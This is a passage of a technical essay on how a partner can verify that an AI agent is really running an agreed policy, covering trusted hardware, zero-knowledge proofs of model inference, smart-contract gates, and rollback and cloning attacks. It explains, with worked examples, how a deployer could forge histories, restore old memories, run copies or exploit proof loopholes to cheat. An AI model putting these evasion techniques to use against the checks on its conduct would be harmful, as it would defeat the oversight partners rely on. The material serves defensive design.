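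Rezabek and colleagues' own method, Data Center Execution Assurance, can also verify the software that manages the server. It requires an extra signature, for which Sakurai cites a delay of 300 to 550 milliseconds. That delay is trivial before a large transaction. The software check is useful when the deployer rents a whole physical server, because the deployer may then control the hypervisor. In that case, moving the machine to a data centre stops physical attacks but not necessarily software attacks. A managed virtual machine is safer because the host controls the hypervisor.

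Hardware held by a neutral host can still be physically attacked. KU Leuven (2025) announced a related attack, Battering RAM, and warned that data-centre maintenance staff or a government could carry it out without leaving a trace. The host also has to be neutral between the two parties involved. Amazon's data centre is a reasonable choice for two small firms, but not for a firm negotiating with Amazon.

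### Several vendors' hardware

The deployer could run the same policy on an Intel machine and an AMD machine, and the partner could accept a move only if both signed it. If each machine's attestation had an independent 10% chance of being forgeable, the chance that both were would be 1%. This is a good defence against a flaw like Fabricked, which affects only AMD. (The researchers did not establish whether Intel has a similar flaw, because Intel's checking mechanism is undocumented.)

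But the failures are correlated, because TEE.fail and DDRop each affect both makers. A deployer who owns both machines and has the equipment and skill to attack one can probably attack the other, so the chance could remain close to 10%.

Requiring two signatures also makes an honest deployer more likely to be rejected. If each machine has a 1% false-rejection rate, the pair has a rate of about 2%. The policy should use integer arithmetic so that rounding differences do not make the two machines choose different moves. A second vendor helps most when the second machine is also at a different neutral host, so that no single deployer or dishonest technician can reach both.

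### Inspecting the site

If the deployer must keep the machine on its own premises, the partner can send someone to look at it. Sakurai describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, which keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Its methods include having members see a machine in person and attaching tamper-evident radio tags. Adding a machine requires a majority vote. Chuang and colleagues likewise suggest that users accept only specific processors known to be in secure places.

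An inspection shows the machine's state on one day, so it can miss that the deployer extracted a signing key earlier if the attack left no trace. The machine's identity and keys should therefore be reset in the inspector's presence, where the hardware allows it, before the partner adds the processor to its approved list. After that, someone has to prevent the deployer from opening the machine. Seals can help, but the partner has to learn of a broken seal before making its next move, which may require a guard or continuous monitoring.

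These costs make sense for two banks that will deal with each other for years, but little sense for an agent created for a single transaction, where renting a machine from a host that both sides already trust is far cheaper.

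## Zero-knowledge proofs that the committed policy chose the action

A partner who trusts neither the chip maker nor any host can ask for a proof of inference, a cryptographic proof that a committed model produced a given output from a given input. The deployer can then run the agent on any machine, because the check doesn't depend on who controls the hardware. The partner also doesn't need to see the weights. But for a large language model, the fastest systems take several dozen times as long to prove an answer as to compute it.

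### What the proof states

Let *C* be the deployer's weight commitment, *x* the history of the game so far, and *a* the action the partner received. The deployer proves this statement: "I know weights *W* that match *C*, and the policy with weights *W* answers *x* with *a*." In symbols, it knows *W* and a salt *s* such that

Com(*W*, *s*) = *C* and *f*(*W*, *x*) = *a*,

where Com is the commitment function and *f* is the policy's fixed code. Both sides see *C*, *x* and *a*. The private part, *W* and *s*, is called the witness. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, describe the general procedure as three algorithms. The first turns the computation into a proving key and a verification key, the second uses the proving key and the witness to make a proof, and the third uses the verification key to accept or reject it without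 seeing the witness.

Without *C*, the statement would prove almost nothing, since almost any action can come from some set of weights. If the partner didn't recognise *x*, the deployer could prove that its policy defects after a defection that never happened. The statement must also say that the deployer knows the weights, because a proof that they merely exist would be worthless. A file of 2,000 four-byte weights has 64,000 bits and its hash has 256, so an enormous number of other files share the same hash, and some of them surely encode policies that defect, though nobody can find one. Song therefore requires "knowledge soundness", meaning that a prover can pass only if it holds the witness.

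A useful proof system has three properties:

- *Completeness:* an honest deployer's proof passes. This corresponds to a false-rejection rate of zero, or close to it.
- *Soundness:* a deployer whose statement is false has only a tiny chance of passing. This chance is the forgery probability. Solberg puts the error for Sable at 2⁻¹⁰³ under a standard idealised model of hash functions, so even 2⁶⁰ attempts would succeed with a probability of only about one in nine trillion.
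- *Zero knowledge:* someone without the weights could simulate a proof that looks the same, so the proof itself cannot reveal anything about them. The partner still learns from the actions. After 100 rounds it knows how the policy answered 100 situations.

If the partner supplies its own record as *x* and the move it received as *a*, the proof rules out the same tricks as re-running the policy would. The proof also comes as late as a re-run, so a partner who moves first still needs some reason to expect that an unproven action will fail or leave the deployer worse off.

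### Turning a network into equations

A proof system works with exact equations between whole numbers, so the deployer must first convert the policy to integers. With a scale of 128, for example, a weight of 0.37 becomes 47, which stands for about 0.367. The system then does all its arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, keeping only the remainder after division by *p*. Sable's prime is 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, or about 2.1 billion, so each number fits in a 32-bit word.

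The deployer runs the integer policy and records every intermediate value, such as the output of each layer. It must commit to these values and to the weights before it learns which random points the partner will check, because otherwise it could fit false values to those points.

In practice the two sides don't need to exchange messages. Using a method called Fiat–Shamir, the deployer derives each random number by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it cannot learn the number before fixing the earlier messages.

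### A matrix product checked by hand

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Suppose the last layer of a small policy receives the values 1, 2, 2 and 3 and computes a score for each action. The weights for cooperating are 2, 1, 3 and 2, which give a score of 16. The weights for defecting are 1, 0, 1 and 2, which give 9, so the policy cooperates. The deployer can prove both scores with the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a long sum to a single multiplication.

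1. *Combine the two scores.* The partner picks a random number, say 2, and adds twice the second row of weights to the first. The combined row is 4, 1, 5, 6, and the combined score should be 16 + 2 × 9 = 34. Only one claim is left to check, that 4×1 + 1×2 + 5×2 + 6×3 = 34.
2. *Fold the sum in half.* The deployer pairs each number in the first half with its counterpart in the second, and replaces each pair with a straight line that passes through the first number at *t* = 0 and the second at *t* = 1. The weights 4 and 5 become 4 + *t*, and 1 and 6 become 1 + 5*t*. The layer's values become 1 + *t* and 2 + *t*. The deployer multiplies and adds these to get (4 + *t*)(1 + *t*) + (1 + 5*t*)(2 + *t*) = 6 + 16*t* + 6*t*², and sends the result. The partner checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claim: 6 + 28 = 34. It then picks a random *t*, say 3, where the polynomial equals 108.
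3. *Fold again.* At *t* = 3 the weights are 7 and 16 and the values are 4 and 5. The next polynomial is (7 + 9*t*)(4 + *t*) = 28 + 43*t* + 9*t*². The partner checks that 28 + 80 = 108 and picks *t* = 2, where the polynomial equals 150.
4. *Check the last product.* One weight, 25, and one value, 6, remain, and 25 × 6 = 150. The deployer opens its commitments to show that the committed weights really do fold to 25 and the committed values to 6.

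Now suppose the deployer wants to defect and claims that defection scored 17. The combined score becomes 16 + 2 × 17 = 50, so the deployer has to send a false polynomial in step 2. It could send 14 + 16*t* + 6*t*², which passes because 14 + 36 = 50. This polynomial equals 116 at *t* = 3 instead of 108, so the deployer needs another false polynomial in step 3. It could send 32 + 43*t* + 9*t*², which passes because 32 + 84 = 116. At *t* = 2 this second polynomial equals 154, but the committed numbers multiply to 150, so the partner rejects the proof.

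The lie goes undetected only if the partner happens to draw a random number at which the false and true values agree. The false scores agree with the true ones for at most one number in step 1, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two points in each later step. Sable draws these numbers from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so a forgery of this layer would succeed with a probability of at most 5 in 2¹²⁴.

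This takes longer than multiplying eight pairs of numbers, but it scales well. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs almost 17 million multiplications. The sumcheck needs only 12 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms in the sum. The deployer still has to go through all the numbers.

### Tables for everything else

Networks also contain steps that are awkward to write as sums and products. One is ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For these steps, the proof system publishes a table of every valid pair of input and output, such as (−2, 0) and (3, 3) for ReLU, and the deployer proves that every pair it used is in the table.

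It can check all the pairs together. Suppose each pair has a number, and the policy used entries 2, 5 and 2. The deployer declares that it used entry 2 twice and entry 5 once. The partner picks a random α, and the two sides of this equation have to match:

1/(α − 2) + 1/(α − 5) + 1/(α − 2) = 2/(α − 2) + 1/(α − 5).

An invalid pair, such as one numbered 9, would add 1/(α − 9) to the left side, and no term on the right would match it. This technique is called LogUp.

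Arithmetic modulo a prime leaves two loopholes that the designer has to close. First, 9 and 106 are equal modulo 97, so with that prime the deployer could report a score of 106 for defection and satisfy every equation. To prevent this, the system must also prove that each number lies in its proper range, which it can do with more table lookups. Second, 97 copies of the same invalid entry would add 97/(α − 9), which is zero modulo 97. Sable's prime, *p*, is far larger, but its largest proof makes about a trillion lookups, enough to repeat an invalid entry *p* times. Solberg closes this loophole by splitting the lookups into chunks of at most 2³⁰, about half of *p*.

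### Where the time goes

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, give several reasons why proving takes so much longer than computing. AI chips specialise in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, whereas proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The deployer also has to keep, encode and commit to intermediate values that ordinary inference throws away. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Sable commits to about 600 billion of these values. They take up several terabytes, so Sable handles one layer at a time and recomputes values it has no room to store.

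*zkLLMPoT* (2026) breaks down the proving time for four language models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, each reading 512 tokens. Between 56% and 64% of the time went on softmax, the step in the attention mechanism that turns scores for every pair of tokens into proportions. The layers that multiply by weights took only 4.1 to 6.0 seconds out of a total of 41 to 59. A small policy network without attention has no attention softmax to prove.

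### From zkLLM to FlashProve

In 2024, zkLLM became the first working proof system for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, according to its developers' project page, *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*. It took about 15 minutes per inference. A year later, zkGPT proved an inference by the much smaller GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on an ordinary processor. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) object in *DeepProve* that zkGPT is a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM covers only parts of the process, such as softmax.

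A language model produces one token at a time and, in effect, rereads the whole text for each new one, so proving every pass separately would repeat most of the work. DeepProve instead waits until the answer is complete and then proves that the whole sequence is correct. Gailly and colleagues used it to prove every token of GPT-2's answers at about 174 tokens a minute, and of Gemma 3's at 86. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute.

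Two systems that handle much larger models came out in November 2026. Sable proves inference for models with about 32 billion parameters on one GPU. FlashProve, from Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, does so for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) motivates the work by pointing out that users cannot tell whether a routing service or an attacker has secretly substituted another model. The performance figures below are Anthropic's measurements, as reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

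| System | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | under 200 kB | – | – |
| zkGPT (2025) | 124 million | 21.8 s per inference | – | – | – |
| DeepProve (2026) | 124 million | 0.34 s per token | – | 1–3.7 s | – |
| Sable (2026) | 32.5 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | 50 times |
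| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | 221–226 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB per request | 17–21 s | 72–94 times |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Sable's slowdown is relative to Solberg's own integer program. Sable is about 90 times slower than a fast commercial-style server running the same model in 8-bit floating point, a slowdown similar to FlashProve's. Per parameter and per token, Solberg finds Sable 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because Sable ran on a newer GPU. FlashProve is in the same range as Sable, counting only the parameters used for each token. Xia and colleagues also list a company's report of proving a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on one GPU. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes real-time proofs for the most advanced models as increasingly plausible in the coming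 years.

When the stakes are high, the cost of a proof is already modest. Solberg estimates that the deployer would pay 6.4 cents for a proof covering 4,096 tokens. The partner only has to download the proof and spend 19 seconds checking it on one processor core. This division of work suits a commitment because the partner would be tempted to skip a burdensome check.

Delay may be a bigger problem than cost. FlashProve proves far more tokens per second when it batches requests, but each request in a batch of 24 takes almost four minutes. A request proved alone takes about one minute at the 17.41 tokens per second that Razzaq reports.

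### What each proof covers

A partner has to check which part of an answer the proof covers. Sable's proof covers every generated token and the rule that decides when the answer ends. If the model chooses at random, the proof also shows that the draw followed from the agreed seed. For a policy that cooperates 60% of the time, this prevents the deployer from choosing when the policy defects.

According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks only that one token is the model's top choice given the preceding text. That is enough for an agent that reads the history and answers with a single word, as long as everything fits into 1,024 tokens. It isn't enough for an agent that reasons before deciding, because the check doesn't cover the reasoning, which the deployer could have written. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but against a looser rule than "top choice". FlashProve doesn't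 prove random sampling, and it accepts a truncated reply as complete, so a deployer could cut off a last sentence in which the agent made a concession.

Unlike FlashProve, Sable does not hide the weights. Each Sable proof reveals a few numbers from an encoded copy of the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them all. This doesn't matter to a deployer that has published its policy. If the weights were hidden, the deployer would compute Sable's commitment itself and could include numbers outside the permitted range, and the equations would then no longer guarantee a unique answer. Solberg proposes one extra proof per model that its weights are in range, but has not built it.

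FlashProve's commitment takes about 39 minutes to create and covers about 16 million requests, after which the deployer needs a new one to keep the weights hidden. The partner should have a way to confirm that the new commitment contains the same policy, because otherwise the deployer could use the renewal to switch policies.

Software errors can undermine a sound protocol. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the FlashProve protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. For soundness, the partner has to trust the verifier but not the deployer's prover, because a prover error can make an honest deployer fail but cannot make a correct verifier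 accept a false statement.

### Proving a sample of the layers

A deployer can save time by proving only part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides a model into chunks and has the deployer commit to the values that pass between them. After that, the verifier chooses which chunks the deployer must prove. The deployer must always prove the first and last chunks, which connect the computation to the prompt and the answer.

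Lim and Yong tried this on Llama-2-70B, using an ordinary processor and 2 terabytes of memory. The provider proved five of 163 chunks in 1,259 seconds. The proof was 4.34 MiB and took 46.3 seconds to check. They do not claim zero knowledge.

Two of the five chunks are fixed and the other three are sampled at random from the remaining 161, so a single false chunk among those 161 has a 1.9% chance of being sampled. As with random checks on moves, this is poor protection against one valuable defection. The deployer could alter the values entering one middle layer to make the network more likely to defect, then compute every later layer correctly. Lim and Yong calculate that finding the same false chunk with 95% probability would take 160 independent checks, but a partner in a one-shot game gets only one.

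Retries weaken this further. If the sample depends only on the provider's own commitment, the provider can keep changing the commitment slightly until it gets a sample it likes. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. If eight chunks are false and the sample contains 20 chunks, one attempt exposes the provider about 66% of the time, so it would need three attempts on average to get a favourable sample. The partner can prevent this by recording a single commitment and then supplying a fresh random number.

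Lim and Yong also used test parameters that their own program generated. In their type of proof system, whoever generates the parameters may know a secret that lets them forge proofs, so a deployer must never generate the parameters for its own proofs. Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions and have no such secret.

### The gap between the integer model and the served one

All these systems prove computations by an integer version of the model, while most providers serve a floating-point version. A floating-point model on a busy server may not have a single correct output to prove, since its rounding can change with the batch size.

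The two versions perform about equally well on average. Sable's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The versions differ much more in which token they choose next. Lim and Yong found 84.8% to 84.9% agreement on the next token, close to the 86.3% for Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg cites disagreement rates of 6.8% and 9.4% for FlashProve on two sets of text. At Sable's 86.3% agreement rate, the two versions would write the same 20 tokens about 5% of the time if disagreements were independent.

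Conversion can also badly damage the model without invalidating the proof. In Lim and Yong's early experiments, a standard conversion tool reduced one important set of values to 12 bits, and the model produced nonsense. It recovered with about 24 bits. A proof would have been equally valid for the broken model, since it concerns only the integers in the commitment.

For a reciprocity policy, the difference between the floating-point and integer versions can make an honest deployer look like a cheat. Suppose the deployer serves the floating-point policy but can prove only the integer one, and the two disagree on 13.7% of moves, as Sable's versions do on tokens. In the running example, with no forgeries, that false-rejection rate would reduce the deployer's honesty in equilibrium to about 78%. Song shows that missing proofs can also leak information: if proof failures depend on the model's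 hidden numbers, someone who sends enough queries can learn about those numbers from which answers lack a proof.

The simplest solution is to serve the integer version and have the partner inspect that version from the start. This is practical even for fairly large models, since Solberg's program generates 26.6 tokens per second with Qwen3-32B. A deployer who wants to keep a faster floating-point server needs a different kind of proof.

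### FlashProve-Next and the computation it tolerates

Song lets the server run as usual while the software records each operation's inputs and outputs. Afterwards, a separate program commits to the record and proves a random sample of operations and tokens. For each sampled operation, it computes the expected output from the server's recorded inputs and allows a limited rounding error, rather than comparing the whole computation with an integer model. Small errors therefore cannot build up from layer to layer into a different answer.

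Tests on five models produced no false rejections in about 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication and 1.96 million other checks, a clear advantage over proving an integer stand-in for the model. The prototype is still slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The proof that the latest version fully hides the model's secrets is unfinished.

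The more serious limitation is that the guarantee allows much of the computation to be false. Song states that at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response and still be accepted. Lowering both limits from 50% to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

These limits are meant to stop providers from cutting costs, and they don't fit a social dilemma. Suppose an agent reasons for 200 tokens, then gives its move in one. Changing that move falsifies 0.5% of the tokens. A random sample of 105 tokens would miss the change about 59% of the time, and the deployer can retry with a new salt until the sample misses it. Song acknowledges that the system is not meant to catch small changes to the output by a provider who has done all the computation an honest provider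 would.

The partner could require every proof to include the final move, as Lim and Yong always prove the last chunk. The deployer could then change an earlier token instead, for example by inserting "the partner cheated last time" into the reasoning, and let the genuine model generate the move from the altered text. To rule this out, the proof has to cover every token and every operation that affects the move.

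FlashProve-Next also leaves out an attack that Song calls "prefix collapse". The provider sets the model's internal values for the earlier text to zero from some layer onwards. This can remove most of the work of processing that text while making only a small share of the operations count as false. Song considers the attack too exotic for a provider trying to cut costs, and has not measured its effect on answers. But in a repeated game, the earlier text records what the agent's partner did. Erasing part of it could cause a reciprocating agent to lose the information that its partner had cooperated.

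### Small policies with a memory

Policies trained by reinforcement learning are often tiny compared with language models, so if the deployer has disclosed the policy, the partner should simply re-run it. A proof is useful when the policy is secret, or when the partner may later need to convince an arbitrator who isn't allowed to see the weights.

Making the network smaller cuts proving time by a smaller proportion. *NanoZK* (2026) gives times for one type of network block at widths from 64 to 768. The narrowest took 4.8 seconds to prove and the widest 6.3, because the lookup table takes up most of the time and hardly changes with width. Checking took about 21 milliseconds, and each proof was 2,016 bytes. A 2,000-weight policy is smaller than the narrowest block, since a single 64-by-64 matrix has 4,096 weights, but it would probably still take around five seconds to prove with this method.

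Many such policies are also recurrent, which means that at each step the network takes the latest observation and its memory from the previous step, and returns an action and a new memory. If the proof covers only the latest step, the deployer can start that step from a false memory, such as one that records three defections by a partner who never defected. The deployer must therefore also prove that the previous step produced the old memory, and so on back to an agreed starting state.

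*zkRNN* (Zarinjouei, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof system for this kind of network. The system hides the weights and the memory, and combines the proofs of successive steps into one. In tests on sequences of up to 256 steps, the proof stayed at roughly 18 KB and took less than 10 seconds to check, while the proving time grew in proportion to the number of steps.

The deployer can also extend the proof as the sequence continues, which saves a lot of time in a long game. If each step took one second to prove, extending the same proof through 256 rounds would take 256 seconds, or a little over four minutes. Starting again from the first step in every round would mean proving 32,896 steps, which would take more than nine hours.

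The deployer can prove each move in time only if the game is slow enough. If a recurrent step takes about as long as one of the *NanoZK* blocks, the deployer needs around five seconds to prove a move, and the partner may need up to ten more to check the proof. That is fast enough for two companies' agents exchanging offers once a minute, but agents that trade several times a second would have to accept proofs that arrive after the moves. Proving a move by Lerer and Peysakhovich's engineered tit-for-tat agent would take much longer than proving a single run of its small networks, because the agent simulates the game to estimate how much its partner gained by cheating. If it ran its networks 1,000 times in those simulations, the proof would have to cover all 1,000 runs and the random numbers used in them.

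The two sides can reduce the delay by agreeing to require proofs only for defections, since a partner who receives cooperation has nothing to complain about. Two genuine reciprocators might then never need a proof. With a recurrent policy, though, a defection in round 200 depends on the memory from all 199 earlier rounds. At five seconds a step, a deployer that had proved nothing earlier would need almost 17 minutes to justify its move, so it should keep extending the proof in the background even while both sides cooperate.

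## Making the proven policy control what the agent does

A proof of inference shows, after the fact, that the committed policy chose one particular action. Remote attestation shows which program is running now, but the deployer can stop that program a minute later and start another. A partner could hold valid proofs for 50 moves and a fresh attestation report, and still lose out on move 51. The guardrail that Jin and colleagues built has the same limit, because the developer can provide a signed report for one answer and then skip the guardrail for the next.

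Evidence of which policy is running constrains the deployer only if the agent's actions depend on that evidence. A gate can block any action that comes without valid evidence, so that the deployer can still run other programs but only the inspected policy can move money.

### How a gate works

Suppose the two sides in the running example trade credits. The partner moves first by transferring storage credits. The deployer's agent cooperates by sending back computing credits, which are worth 3 to the partner and 2 to the deployer. Both kinds of credit are entries on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep and check. The gate is a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that neither side can alter alone.

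1. *The deployer locks the computing credits in the contract.* The contract names the one key whose signature can release them, a deadline for the agent's answer, and what happens if no answer arrives.
2. *The partner checks the agent.* The agent has created its signing key inside a TEE, and an attestation report ties that key to the inspected policy.
3. *The partner checks the contract.* It reads the code, confirms that the key is the attested one, and makes sure the deployer has no other way to withdraw the credits.
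4. *The partner moves.* It transfers its storage credits through the contract, with a signed note reading "cooperate, encounter 17, round 1".
5. *The agent answers.* It runs the policy on that note and signs either "send the credits to the partner" or "return them to the deployer", with the same encounter and round numbers.
6. *The contract checks the answer.* If the signature and numbers are right and the round has no earlier answer, the contract carries out the instruction.

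If the deployer swaps in a policy that always defects, the new program lacks the key, so its order to return the credits has no effect.

A proof of inference can replace the key. The contract then stores the weight commitment and accepts an instruction only with a proof that the committed policy chose it in reply to the partner's signed move. The partner no longer has to trust the hardware to protect a key, which anyone who extracted it from the TEE could use to get any instruction accepted. But every computer on the blockchain has to repeat the check, which makes a proof of nearly 19 megabytes, like FlashProve's, impractical. A neutral firm could hold the credits and check such proofs instead.

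Existing gate designs mostly serve another purpose. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes Turnkey, a service whose isolated signer signs only requests that meet a set policy. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) proposes a device that signs a request only after it passes five layers of checks. The device fixes the user's instruction before the agent reads anything from outside, so the agent cannot alter it later. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes a wallet contract that pays only if the user has signed a mandate for the payment or the payment satisfies rules stored on the blockchain. The contract can also require an attestation report for the approved code.

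These gates protect an owner from a faulty or hijacked agent, but the partner needs protection from the owner. Under Acharya's design, which has not been tested in practice, the owner could sign a new mandate. For a reciprocity policy, any change to the conditions should require the partner's signature too.

### False histories

The contract can check who signed an answer, but not whether the deployer told the agent the truth. If the deployer falsely reports a defection, tit-for-tat retaliates, the genuine key signs the answer, and the contract returns the credits to the deployer.

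The agent should therefore accept only moves that the partner has signed. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) proposes signed envelopes that keep a message intact as it passes through several agents. A signature alone is not enough, because the deployer could later reuse a "defect" that the partner signed in round 2. Each record also needs the encounter number, the round number and a hash of the previous record, so that the agent can detect old or missing records.

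Silence is harder to deal with, because the deployer can discard the partner's message and a policy that treats silence as defection will then retaliate. The agent can't require a signed defection before retaliating, since a partner who intends to cheat is unlikely to sign one. But the contract has its own record of whether the partner's credits arrived before the deadline, so it can reject any retaliation that the record doesn't support.

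*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) chains together proofs of the agent's own computation. The owner registers the agent on a blockchain under an identifier that includes a commitment to its program, a hash of its configuration and the owner's identity. The agent first uses face recognition to prove that its owner is operating it, and then proves that its configuration matches the registered one. It then proves at every turn that the registered program processed the latest inputs correctly. Each proof includes a check of the one before, so the deployer cannot skip, repeat or reorder turns.

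The system also uses zkTLS to prove that data came from a particular website's server. This would stop a deployer from inventing a market price that the policy depends on, though a genuine source can still be wrong. If the agent queries a language model over the internet, zkTLS proves that the reply came from the provider but not how the provider computed it, so it would not detect the provider swapping in a different model.

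In tests on an Apple M1 computer, each turn took 38 to 40 seconds to prove, although the program ran in under 20 milliseconds. Checking the proof took 43 milliseconds after the first turn and 93 after the third. In the paper's theory, the proof has a constant size of 150 to 250 kB, but in the tests it grew by about 250 kB a turn. At these rates, a game of 100 rounds would take more than an hour to prove and end with a proof of about 25 MB.

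### Restored memories

A TEE protects data in the processor's working memory, which is lost when the machine restarts. To keep data across restarts, the agent has to save it on a disk that the deployer controls. Encryption and signatures prevent the deployer from reading or editing the saved file, but the deployer can carry out a rollback attack by giving the agent an older file that is equally genuine. According to *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025), a restarting program cannot tell this attack from an ordinary crash.

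Suppose an agent plays a version of tit-for-tat that retaliates once for each defection. The partner defects in round 4, and the agent retaliates in round 5 and records the defection as punished. Before round 6, the deployer restarts the agent with its memory file from round 4. That file shows the defection as unpunished, so the agent retaliates again, although the partner has gone back to cooperating. The deployer can repeat this in every round.

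When an agent has only one partner, the partner can help it detect outdated memory with little overhead. *Fidelius* (2018), a system for protecting passwords and other secrets in web browsers, has the remote server keep a revision number and send it at the start of each session. If the number doesn't match the one in the saved data, the protected program detects that someone has restored an older version or deleted something. The partner can likewise include the latest round number and a hash of the last record in each signed move, and the agent can refuse to continue from an older memory.

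This does not work if the agent deals with many partners, because each partner has only part of the record. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an account with a balance of 300. The owner sends 100 to one person and 200 to another, restores the original balance, and sends 100 to a third. A deployer could promise the same computing credits to several partners in this way.

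The usual defence is a counter that only goes up. The agent stores the current count with its memory and rejects any memory file whose count is lower than the counter's. The counter must be kept where the deployer cannot reset it. Intel's built-in counters were a poor choice when Matetic and colleagues tested them. Each increase took 80 to 250 milliseconds, reinstalling Intel's software deleted the counters, and the storage wore out after about a million writes. An agent that updated its memory four times a second would have worn it out in about three days.

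ROTE keeps the counters on other machines instead. Whenever the agent updates its memory, it sends the new count to protected programs on several other processors, and after a restart it retrieves the latest count from them. This adds only 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network. The deployer could defeat the system only by resetting every machine in the group to its initial state, so the group should include machines owned by the partner or others.

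*Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, offers the same protection as a cloud service. The agent signs each new version of its memory, together with the version's sequence number, and adds it to a ledger. After a restart, the agent sends a fresh random number. Several TEEs that hold the end of the ledger sign the latest entry along with that number, so the deployer cannot pass off an old reply as current. With its data kept in memory, the service handled about 50,000 requests a second with a delay of about 3 milliseconds. With ordinary cloud storage, it handled about 3,000 writes a second with a delay of 30 milliseconds.

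Detecting a rollback doesn't restore the lost memory. Chu and colleagues point out that detection alone turns the attack into a denial of service, because the agent stops. Their system uses backup machines to copy and recover everything the agent writes, which slowed most test programs by no more than 19%. An honest deployer will sometimes need to restore an older file, for example after data corruption. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues allow this if a policy authorises it (*It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, 2025). Here the policy could require signatures from both sides.

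### Several copies of one agent

Preventing rollback doesn't prevent the deployer from running many copies of the same agent at once. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 applications built for SGX, Intel's TEE for single programs, and found 14 that an attacker could exploit by running copies. Three of the 14 already used counters against rollback. SGX cannot distinguish the copies because they have the same measurement. Copies on one machine can also open the same encrypted files, so they can all read a secret that one of them saves.

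A slightly unreliable tit-for-tat policy might return cooperation 90% of the time. The deployer starts 20 copies with the same memory and gives each one the partner's cooperative move. There is an 88% chance that at least one copy defects. If one does, the deployer submits that answer and discards the rest. The contract's limit of one answer per round doesn't prevent this, because the deployer chooses among the answers before submitting one.

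The two sides can prevent this by choosing the random draw jointly, as in the scheme of Canetti and colleagues. The agent commits to its random number before the partner moves, and the partner sends its own number with the move. Every copy must then give the same answer, so a deployer that dislikes the answer can only withhold it.

A policy without randomness needs a similar precaution if it uses information that only the deployer supplies. Otherwise, the deployer could, for example, run one copy with a budget of 100 and another with a budget of 50, and submit whichever answer it prefers. The contract should record a hash of all the inputs before the agent runs, then accept only one answer for those inputs and none for any others. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) similarly assumes a limited number of retries that others can audit.

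Another option is to limit the number of copies. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) uses leases to control how many instances may run. In earlier work, Briongos and colleagues had each copy check the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, for traces of other copies. This detected copies very accurately, but only on the same machine.

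### Information that the agent must forget

Cooperation sometimes requires the partner to reveal a secret, such as the most it could pay. The partner may be willing to share this with the policy for one round but worry about what the deployer will do with it later. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies agents that can commit to forgetting. Such an agent could run in a TEE, with attestation showing that its program deletes the information after use. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test an implementation.

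In one of its examples, a shopkeeper offers the same item to the same customer on two days. The customer's value for the item is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the shopkeeper remembers the first day, buying reveals that the customer can afford a higher price, so customers are less willing to buy that day. The shopkeeper's best plan is then to charge 0.3 on the first day, and on the second day 0.6 to those who bought and 0.3 to those who didn't. This earns 0.45 on average over the two days. If the shopkeeper provably forgets the first day, customers don't need a promise that it won't use the information, and it can charge 0.5 on both days and earn 0.50.

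Forgetting can also undermine reciprocity. Schlegel and Sun show that building a reputation doesn't work against someone who won't remember it. In their example, a carpet seller cannot wear down a buyer who forgets how long they have been haggling, so the seller gives in. By the same logic, a tit-for-tat agent cannot punish a move it has forgotten. The agent's partner should therefore check that the program deletes its secrets but keeps the record of moves.

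The deletion also achieves nothing if the deployer can restore an older memory file that contains the secret, or if a second copy of the agent still has it.

### Actions outside the policy

A deployer can run a reciprocal agent and defect through another one. In Cleanup, a game where apples grow only if someone clears the river, the inspected agent could take its turn at cleaning while a second agent with the same owner only eats apples. A valid proof for every move of the first agent would not help the other players. The inspected policy therefore needs exclusive control of whatever the deal covers.

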